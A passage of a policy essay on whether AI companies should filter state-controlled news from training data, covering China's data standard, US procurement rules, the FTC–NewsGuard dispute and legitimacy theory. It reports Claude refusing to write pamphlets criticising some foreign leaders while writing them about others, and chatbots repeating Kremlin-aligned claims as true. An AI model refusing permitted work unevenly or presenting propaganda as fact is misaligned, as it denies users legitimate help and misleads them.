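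China has gone furthest in regulating the training data itself. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to use lawful sources, and a technical standard sets out how to check them. The current version, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and replaced a 2024 document with largely the same approach. Developers must assess a sample from each source before collecting data, and must not collect from the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal or unhealthy". The standard also requires a second check after collection.

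The standard lists 31 risks. Many would be familiar to a Western developer, such as obscenity, discrimination, and breaches of privacy or copyright. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values" and is openly political. It includes:

- inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system
- endangering national security or damaging the country's image
- inciting separatism or undermining national unity and social stability

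Under these categories, a newspaper that regularly reports on Xinjiang or calls for multi-party elections could easily exceed the 5% limit. The developer would then have to exclude the whole newspaper, including its sports pages. The 2024 document also barred developers from training on information that Chinese law requires networks to block, which extended the country's existing web censorship to training data.

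The standard is formally voluntary, but a company must register a public chatbot with the authorities before launching it, and the standard describes what reviewers expect. An excluded publisher has no comparable procedure for challenging its exclusion.

DeepSeek V4 Pro's favourable English answers about the Chinese government, described earlier, are what we would expect if such rules worked. But they are weak evidence about this standard in particular, because companies also train their models after pretraining to avoid forbidden answers.

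The 5% method is politically neutral, and a developer elsewhere could use it to find state-scripted text. In the Chinese data from Waight and colleagues, known government and news sites, treated as one source, would pass because under 3% of their pages contain matching state text. The two court and government domains on the narrower list might fail because their share could be as high as 12%. The result depends on who defines the bad content and how broadly they define a "source".

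### Neutrality as a condition of American contracts

The United States has no law on which news sources a developer may use, but its government is a large customer. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires language models bought by federal agencies to be ideologically neutral and "truth-seeking", which includes acknowledging uncertainty. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company that breaks the terms can lose its contract and have to pay for shutting the system down.

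The order deals with AI models' answers and doesn't ban any method of selecting training data. In December 2025 guidance, the White House budget office told agencies to collect documents from vendors, such as descriptions of the model and its acceptable uses, and to give users a way to report biased answers. It did not require companies to hand over their training data.

An exclusion filter could still cause trouble under the order. If a company deleted news because V-Dem's experts rated a government badly, a critic could call the rating an ideological judgment and the deletion intentional. The company could reply that removing government influence is a kind of neutrality. The order gives no test for deciding between them, and the agency that decides belongs to an administration with strong views about who counts as biased. Explaining the filter publicly would help, since the order is more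 lenient towards judgments that users can see.

### The FTC and NewsGuard

NewsGuard has had to defend its ratings of news sites against the US government. In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer and competition law, demanded its records back to 2018, including its methods, its journalistic materials and the names of its staff and of the outlets it rated. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, had earlier accused NewsGuard of leading "collusive ad-boycotts" against conservative media. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker gives this chronology in *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*.

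| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | The FTC demands NewsGuard's records |
| January 2026 | NewsGuard, having produced over 41,000 pages, petitions the FTC to withdraw the demand |
| February 2026 | NewsGuard sues, alleging retaliation for protected speech |
| March 2026 | The FTC denies the petition |
| April 2026 | The FTC settles with three advertising groups and drops the demand; a judge refuses NewsGuard an injunction, and NewsGuard appeals |

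In its petition, NewsGuard (2026) denied favouring the left and pointed out that Fox News scores higher than MSNBC, and that the conservative Daily Caller scores higher than the liberal Daily Kos. A few such comparisons can't rule out a bias across thousands of sites, but NewsGuard publishes its criteria, so the FTC or anyone else could test the ratings without demanding the names of its staff.

The FTC has restricted NewsGuard's customers but has not ordered NewsGuard to change a rating. As a condition of a merger, the advertising company Omnicom accepted terms that in practice stop it from using NewsGuard. The April settlement then barred Dentsu, WPP and Publicis from steering clients' advertising according to views on "the veracity of news reporting" or an outlet's "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics", unless the client explicitly asks. NewsGuard told the court that the settlement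 had widened the FTC's campaign of retaliation against it.

The judge denied the injunction because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, but allowed it to apply again. NewsGuard argues in its appeal brief that the FTC is restricting its speech by imposing a financial burden, according to MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026). A panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, has since questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about this harm, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. No ruling has been reported. In *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), the same court had earlier refused to lift a block on the FTC's demand for records from another target, a liberal media watchdog.

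The settlements cover advertising companies and do not address AI. The FTC's complaint was about rivals acting together, so a developer that decided alone to use NewsGuard's ratings would be in a different position. Several large developers that agreed on a shared list of excluded outlets would much more closely resemble the advertising companies. Yet outlets could inspect and challenge a shared public list more easily than a separate secret list at each company.

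## Whether a private AI company may make the classification

Outside China, a developer acting alone has broad legal freedom to decide which governments' news to exclude from its training data. Whether the company should be the one to make that decision, and what it owes the people affected, are separate questions.

Lazar (2024) argues in *Lecture I* that people who govern others must justify what they use their power for, how they use it and what gives them the right to it. A perfectly accurate filter would show that a company had used its power for a good purpose, but the company would still have to show that it had decided fairly and had the right to decide.

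### Arguments for letting the company choose

Every corpus involves selection. Zuckerman's *How AI learned to love the Chinese Communist Party* explains that developers took almost all the text they could get, because they found that models become more capable when they learn from huge numbers of documents instead of a careful selection. The text available to them depended on who published most and charged least. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, cites a study in which 71% of major news sites blocked AI systems from retrieving their articles. State media from Qatar, Russia, Turkey and China mostly stayed open. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) adds that taking no position implicitly favours the stronger side. By this argument, a company that refuses to choose among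 sources favours the governments with the largest free archives.

The argument shows that the company is partly responsible for the result whether or not it filters, but not that deletion is the right response, since the company could also pay for independent journalism. Lazar accepts that online systems have no natural starting point, because somebody has to design every option. But he concludes that their designers have more decisions to justify than a lawmaker, who can often leave a subject alone.

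A developer could also claim the same freedom as newspaper editors, who decide which agencies' stories to print without asking the countries concerned, and librarians, who decide which books to buy. Fisher and colleagues point out that the US Supreme Court treated companies' content moderation decisions as protected speech in its 2024 NetChoice ruling. That protection limits what the government can do to a company, but it doesn't make the company's choices fair. The case also concerned social media posts, not training data.

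The comparison with a newspaper has limits too. Readers know which newspaper they are reading, can see what it printed and can buy a different one. Chatbot users can't see what a developer left out of the training data, and many apps from different companies run on the same few models.

Fisher and colleagues describe conditions, which they call "neutrality through diversity", that would strengthen the appeal to editorial freedom. If many models had different and openly declared leanings, people could compare them or pick one that suited them. No such market exists yet, partly because developers rarely disclose their models' leanings. If every large developer filtered by the same index, the market would become less diverse, because the index's mistakes would affect every model.

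A more modest argument is that outside experts are more neutral than a company's staff, who may share political views and know which governments are customers. V-Dem's experts have no stake in an AI company's sales. This is a good reason to prefer an established index to a list that staff drew up in private.

But staff, rather than the experts, would still choose the index, the cut-off and the penalty. Suppose an executive wants to keep American news and drop Hungarian news. The United States ranks 64th in the 2026 World Press Freedom Index and Hungary ranks 74th, so excluding every country below 70th place would achieve this. A cut-off of 0.60 on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy index would exclude American news as well.

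### Arguments against

More than a billion people use AI, and a few companies build most of the models they rely on. Users can't see a training filter and never agreed to it. To illustrate the problem, Lazar imagines an online city called Pre-Emptopolis, where software makes every forbidden act impossible. Nobody there has to obey a law, but it still makes sense to ask what gave the designers the right to set the limits.

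Lazar also observes that laws have to be public to work, because people can't follow a rule they have never heard of. Publicity also lets people criticise the law or openly break it. A training data filter, unlike the Twitter label that NPR disputed, works just as well in secret.

A training filter is much weaker than the software in Pre-Emptopolis, because the company controls only what its own model learns, and anyone can still visit Xinhua's website. But this argument becomes less convincing as more people ask a chatbot about the news instead of reading it themselves.

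Users' acceptance of a company's terms of service is a weak defense of its training filter, because users can't meaningfully consent to a filter they don't know about. The journalists whose work the company excludes may also never have used its chatbot. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) raises acceptance of terms of service as a possible defense for technology companies in general.

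People in the excluded countries have the least say in the classification. A Vietnamese reader can't vote on an American company's policy, although it affects what the company's model knows about Vietnam. But Vietnamese readers have no say over their country's state media either, so leaving its articles in the corpus doesn't give them a voice. The objection is strongest against filters that use country scores, because these also remove the work of independent and exiled journalists, who may be the closest thing those readers have to representatives.

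Good procedures would help only partly. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) defines legitimacy as a widespread belief, among the people subject to a power, that its holders use it rightfully. Social media companies gave people far more ways to speak, but still faced a crisis of trust over whether a handful of firms should set the rules. Meta responded by creating the Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews its decisions about posts. Lazar considers the board's procedures nearly impeccable, but says it lacks the authority to govern because Meta decided on its own to create it. A panel that an AI developer set up to review its training data would lack authority for the same reason.

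### Who could authorise the choice

Lazar and Abiri both want authority to come from the community that lives under the rules. Lazar requires democratic procedures. Abiri suggests that legislatures, regulators or professional bodies adopt the most important rules in public, and that citizens' panels contribute where they are representative.

These proposals are difficult to apply to state media. In Turkmenistan, the government that officially controls the press is the one whose influence the filter is meant to reduce. If it could veto the filter, it would exempt itself. Its consent wouldn't satisfy Lazar anyway, because the country has no democratic procedure through which its people could consent. The US Congress could authorise a filter on behalf of Americans, but then one government would help decide which other governments' news a model learns from.

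Abiri recognises that people in different countries rarely accept one set of global rules, and suggests a shared base with local additions. This could work for a chatbot's answers, which a company can adjust by country, but it works poorly for pretraining because users everywhere get a model trained on the same corpus. If a company deletes Al Jazeera's articles under a rule that American regulators approved, a local policy in Jordan can't make up for their absence from the training data.

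Since no institution can represent everyone affected, a company may have to use less power. It could prefer methods that it can reverse, or that different users can switch on and off. Such methods would not give the company full authority in Lazar's sense, but they would reduce the harm of acting without that authority.

### What "we used V-Dem" explains

Knowing how a media system works doesn't give someone the right to decide what should happen to its newspapers. Similarly, a surveyor may be the best person to judge that a building is unsafe, but that doesn't give the surveyor the right to decide whether to repair it or tear it down. V-Dem asks its experts questions such as how often a government censors the press, not whether a language model should learn from that country's newspapers.

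A company that says it used V-Dem has explained where a number came from, but not why it made the decision. A full explanation would also cover what problem the company wanted to solve, why this index measures it, why it set the cut-off where it did, and why it chose deletion over something milder. Without those answers, citing V-Dem mostly shifts the blame to academics who had no part in the decision, and a company that has them hardly needs the index's reputation.

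Citing a respected index could still make people more willing to accept the filter without making it any better justified. Abiri calls this danger "legitimacy-washing". He distinguishes "thin" legality, meaning published, stable and consistently applied rules, from "thick" legality, in which a political community also writes the rules and can challenge them. He cites research by Fu, Xu and Zhang, who found that thin legality alone made people in China see policies as more legitimate, even online censorship, though signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. A published rule that cites a famous index might win similar acceptance.

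Researchers have also found that global ratings can influence the countries they rate. The political scientists Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons reported in 2015 that countries became more likely to criminalise human trafficking once the US State Department included them in its annual ratings. The legal scholars Kevin Davis and Benedict Kingsbury and the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry have described indicators as a technology of governance, partly because a simple number can hide the disputed judgments behind it. Using an index to choose training data would give the index's makers a new kind of power that they may not want.

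The share of countries in the two worst categories of the World Press Freedom Index rose from 13.7% in its first edition, in 2002, to 52.2% in 2026, according to The Next Web's *The tech industry built the infrastructure that is replacing the press*. A company with a rule excluding both categories would have come to exclude more than half of the countries without making a new decision. Some of the increase may come from the new scoring method that Reporters Without Borders introduced in 2022, so a change in method could have removed a country's newspapers from the company's training data.

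### What the makers of the indices say

Reporters Without Borders' views on who should judge journalism don't support filtering by its own country index. In a statement about the Journalism Trust Initiative, its certification scheme for outlets, it says that neither public authorities nor online platforms should define what counts as journalism. More than 2,000 outlets in 119 countries have registered for the scheme. In an open letter to technology companies, Reporters Without Borders (2025) said they had no need to develop "in-house solutions" because the scheme already existed. Journalism Trust Initiative's *RSF and over 190 media outlets worldwide urge tech giants* lists Agence France-Presse among the signatories.

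Reporters Without Borders has an interest in this argument because it runs the scheme it recommends. But unlike a country score, the scheme covers outlets that choose to apply, and grants can help independent media pay for the audit. According to a description on Capacity4dev, a European Commission site, the European Media Freedom Act encourages using the scheme to identify reliable media. That gives the scheme some of the public backing Abiri looks for, at least in Europe.

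Reporters Without Borders takes the same approach in its requests to governments. It asked the EU to require AI systems that provide news to amplify diverse and reliable sources (Reporters Without Borders, 2024). When it complained this September about chatbots that reproduced Russian state media, it relied on the EU's list of sanctioned outlets rather than Russia's score in its own index, as The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) shows.

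V-Dem and Freedom House don't appear to have taken a public position on filtering training data. A developer could use V-Dem's data without asking, because V-Dem publishes it openly, but neither organization's silence amounts to moral permission.

### Who wants exclusion

Few people have argued against deleting state media from pretraining data because few have asked developers to do it. Most proposals concern the sources a chatbot finds and cites when it searches the web.

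FDD comes closest to recommending that AI companies make the classification themselves. It asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions on the wars in Gaza and Ukraine and the tension over Taiwan, and 57% of the answers cited media it considers state-aligned. It wants AI companies to build their own lists of such outlets, rank those outlets lower and label them, but it doesn't ask the companies to remove the outlets' text from training data. FDD calls ratings of media bias subjective, but considers state alignment much easier to establish from ownership, editorial independence and press freedom in the outlet's home country.

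FDD's classification of Al Jazeera shows how a country rating can become part of a judgment about an outlet. FDD cites the Qatari government's funding, the ruling family's role and Freedom House's "Not Free" rating for the country's media environment. The funding and family ties are evidence about Al Jazeera itself. The rating mostly describes conditions for journalists in Qatar, while much of Al Jazeera's reporting is about other countries. FDD sensibly exempts the BBC because it has editorial freedom. A company that applied the same criteria consistently would also have to look at Voice of America.

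The Global Disinformation Index, a British nonprofit that assesses news sites, has tested exclusion lists in live search. In its *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), researchers asked two models about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. Claude repeated the claims in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%. When repeating a claim, Claude presented it as true 28% of the time and Mistral 48%.

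The researchers then blocked 191 sites from Claude's searches and compared 34 pairs of answers, each with one answer produced without the blocklist and one with it. The blocked sites appeared in the search results for 30 of the answers without the blocklist and one of the answers with it. But the answers agreed with the claims about as often either way (10 and 13 of the 34). The sample is small, and the test did not directly measure the effects of filtering pretraining data. The result suggests that removing known sources may not change a model's conclusions when there is little reliable reporting to replace them. The Global Disinformation Index accepts that a model may cite a sanctioned site if it names the source and gives the necessary context.

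Waight and colleagues don't call for exclusion in their *Nature* study. In a passage Hendrix quotes, they say AI developers should "attend more carefully" to what ends up in training data across languages. In Good Authority, they ask for more transparency about that data.

### What developers say about neutrality and data

The largest developers say they want politically even-handed models, but they describe this mainly in terms of the models' answers. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction, and tested it on about 500 prompts, starting with American English. A month later, Anthropic published a test that gave Claude 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political viewpoints, mostly about American politics, and compared how well it handled each side.

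Neither test would detect the language gap that Waight and colleagues found. A model could treat Democrats and Republicans identically and still repeat the Vietnamese government's account of itself when asked in Vietnamese.

The companies say much less about choosing data. In their 2025 system cards, the documents that accompany new models, OpenAI described filtering for quality, personal information and harmful material such as sexual content involving minors, and Anthropic mentioned removing duplicates and classifying text. Neither described a rule about state ownership or the country of publication. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said leading models had historically leaned left because of the kinds of training data available online. It presented this as a problem to correct, but didn't explain whether it had changed the data or only the later training.

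OpenAI, asked about Russian propaganda in chatbots' answers, said it takes steps to prevent ChatGPT from spreading misleading content linked to state propaganda, according to the Odessa Journal. It attributed part of the issue to search results, not manipulation of the model. But ISD says limited access to data makes it impossible to tell whether large-scale "grooming" of models is happening.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a report led by researchers at Google DeepMind, recommends that developers treat alignment as a public matter and give priority to "public justification and legitimacy". A secret filter based on country scores would be hard to reconcile with that recommendation.

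A company's models may also treat governments unequally for reasons unrelated to data filtering. Claude would write a pamphlet criticising President Trump or King Charles but refused to write one criticising the leaders of China and Saudi Arabia or the king of Thailand, according to *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press story published by WCBI. If a developer deleted those countries' state media from its training data but left such refusals in place, its model would still protect their leaders from criticism.

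### What kind of neutrality a filter could have

The philosopher John Rawls distinguished several meanings of neutrality, and *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) applies them to AI. A procedure can be neutral, a decision-maker can aim not to favour any side, or a decision's effects can fall equally on every side. Rawls thought neutrality of effect was impossible. Any filter for state-controlled media will remove more Chinese text than Norwegian text, so unequal effects alone don't show that a company acted unfairly.

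A company can still aim to be neutral and give what philosophers call public reasons, which people with different politics could accept. For example, liberals, socialists and religious conservatives could all accept excluding an article because a government official wrote it and the model would repeat it without saying who wrote it. Excluding the article because its country doesn't have enough judicial independence depends much more on a liberal idea of good government.

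Even a rule about control isn't perfectly neutral, because someone who believes that newspapers should serve a ruling party won't see party control as a defect. Fisher and colleagues accept that neutrality depends on values such as tolerance, and borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that neutrality can be a matter of degree. Although no rule will satisfy everyone, a company can choose one that fewer people have good reason to reject.

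### What the EU's training summary would reveal

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to publish a summary of their training content. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025. The European Commission's template asks developers to name the large public datasets they used and to describe other sources, such as licensed data, user data and text written by AI. A developer that ran its own web crawl must also list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content it collected, though smaller companies can list fewer.

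Suppose a developer that normally crawls news sites excluded Xinhua. Xinhua's absence from the list would be a clue, since a news agency with a huge archive should easily be in the top 10%. But Xinhua might also be missing because its site blocked the crawler, or because the developer got its text from Common Crawl, which the developer would name as a dataset without having to list every website in it. Xinhua might also appear on the list even though a later filter removed its articles, because the ranking depends on what the developer collected.

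The template also has a section on removing illegal content, where a European company might mention that it removed sanctioned Russian sites. News from a country with a low V-Dem score isn't illegal, so a company wouldn't report a filter based on that score there. The template doesn't require a company to report which index it used, where it set the cut-off, how many documents it deleted in each language or whether any outlet objected. A journalist could use the summary to ask good questions, but couldn't tell from it whether a filter was fair.

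Fisher and colleagues propose a more useful tool for this purpose, a "political nutrition label" that describes a model's leanings and their sources, with separate versions for different countries and languages. A label for Uyghur could state that the developer had deleted a tenth of the available pages, and why. Who should design such labels remains an open question. Disclosure also has limits. Fisher and colleagues note that a biased model can still influence people who know about its bias.

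### Three policies and five tests

Abiri, Lazar, and Fisher and colleagues don't discuss using indices to filter training data, but their work suggests several tests for such a filter. The company should give public reasons, apply its rule equally to allies and rivals, hear appeals and allow outside review. The filter should also remove no more than its purpose requires, a principle European courts call proportionality. The table applies these tests to three policies.

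| Test | Automatic exclusion by country score | Reviewed exclusion by outlet | Source tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reasons | Easy to state, but weak for independent outlets | Strong if the company publishes its evidence | Strong for the tag, weaker for how the company uses it |
| Equal treatment | One cut-off for all, but biased scores carry over | Depends on the reviewers | Every document gets a tag, but steering can favour some sources |
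| Appeal | An outlet can't change its country's score | Possible, but the model needs retraining | Possible, and often without retraining |
| Outside review | Easy to check the list, hard to check the losses | Reviewers need the company's files | Reviewers need access to the model's settings |
| Proportion | Poor | Better, but still removes sports and weather | Good, if the tags work |

Automatic exclusion by country score looks best on transparency, since anyone with the index can work out which countries a published rule excludes. It is much weaker on the reasons it offers to those it excludes. If a company tells the editor of an independent newspaper that it deleted the paper from its training data because experts gave the country 38 points out of 100, the editor can accept the score and still reject the decision. The editor would also have nothing to appeal, because their own conduct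 played no part in the decision.

If the company decides exclusions outlet by outlet, with review, an editor has a specific decision to dispute. The company could contact each outlet before training, show it the evidence and publish the final decision. Abiri recommends short deadlines, written reasons and independent reviewers who can see the full record. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), an earlier proposal, goes further and includes special AI courts.

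Such a review would be affordable. If two people each spent an hour on each of the 1,183 web addresses in Li and colleagues' data, the work would take about 2,400 hours, or a little over a year for one full-time employee. Difficult cases would take longer, and the company would need reviewers who read the languages. But the cost would be tiny compared with that of training a large model, so a company couldn't plausibly say it used country scores because it couldn't afford to examine outlets.

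Equal treatment is harder to guarantee when people make the decisions. Fisher and colleagues have a test that a company could adapt. They call a system uniformly neutral if

**M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L)**

where M is the model's response, x is the request, and K and L are different background facts, such as whether the user lives in a liberal or a conservative state. For a filter, x would be the evidence about an outlet, and K and L would be two countries, one an ally and one a rival. The company could give reviewers a file with the names removed, describing an outlet whose government appoints the board, pays most of the budget and approves the headlines. If reviewers exclude the outlet when they think it is Iranian but keep it when they think it is American, the company isn't applying its rule equally. This wouldn't work for famous outlets that reviewers recognise, and it can't correct evidence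 that was biased before it reached the file.

Hearing appeals before training would avoid most of the trouble of restoring an outlet's articles afterwards. A company should also keep the documents it excludes, because an outlet that wins an appeal gains little if nobody still has its archive.

Source tags interfere least with the corpus, but the company still has to choose which sources the model should imitate or rely on. If it always steers the chatbot towards Wikipedia and away from Al Jazeera, it has demoted Al Jazeera, and users still can't see this.

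With tags, outsiders could test the choice and the company could change it. An auditor could ask the model the same question under several source addresses and compare the answers. A company could let users in different countries choose different settings, which would come closer to the local rules that Abiri favours.
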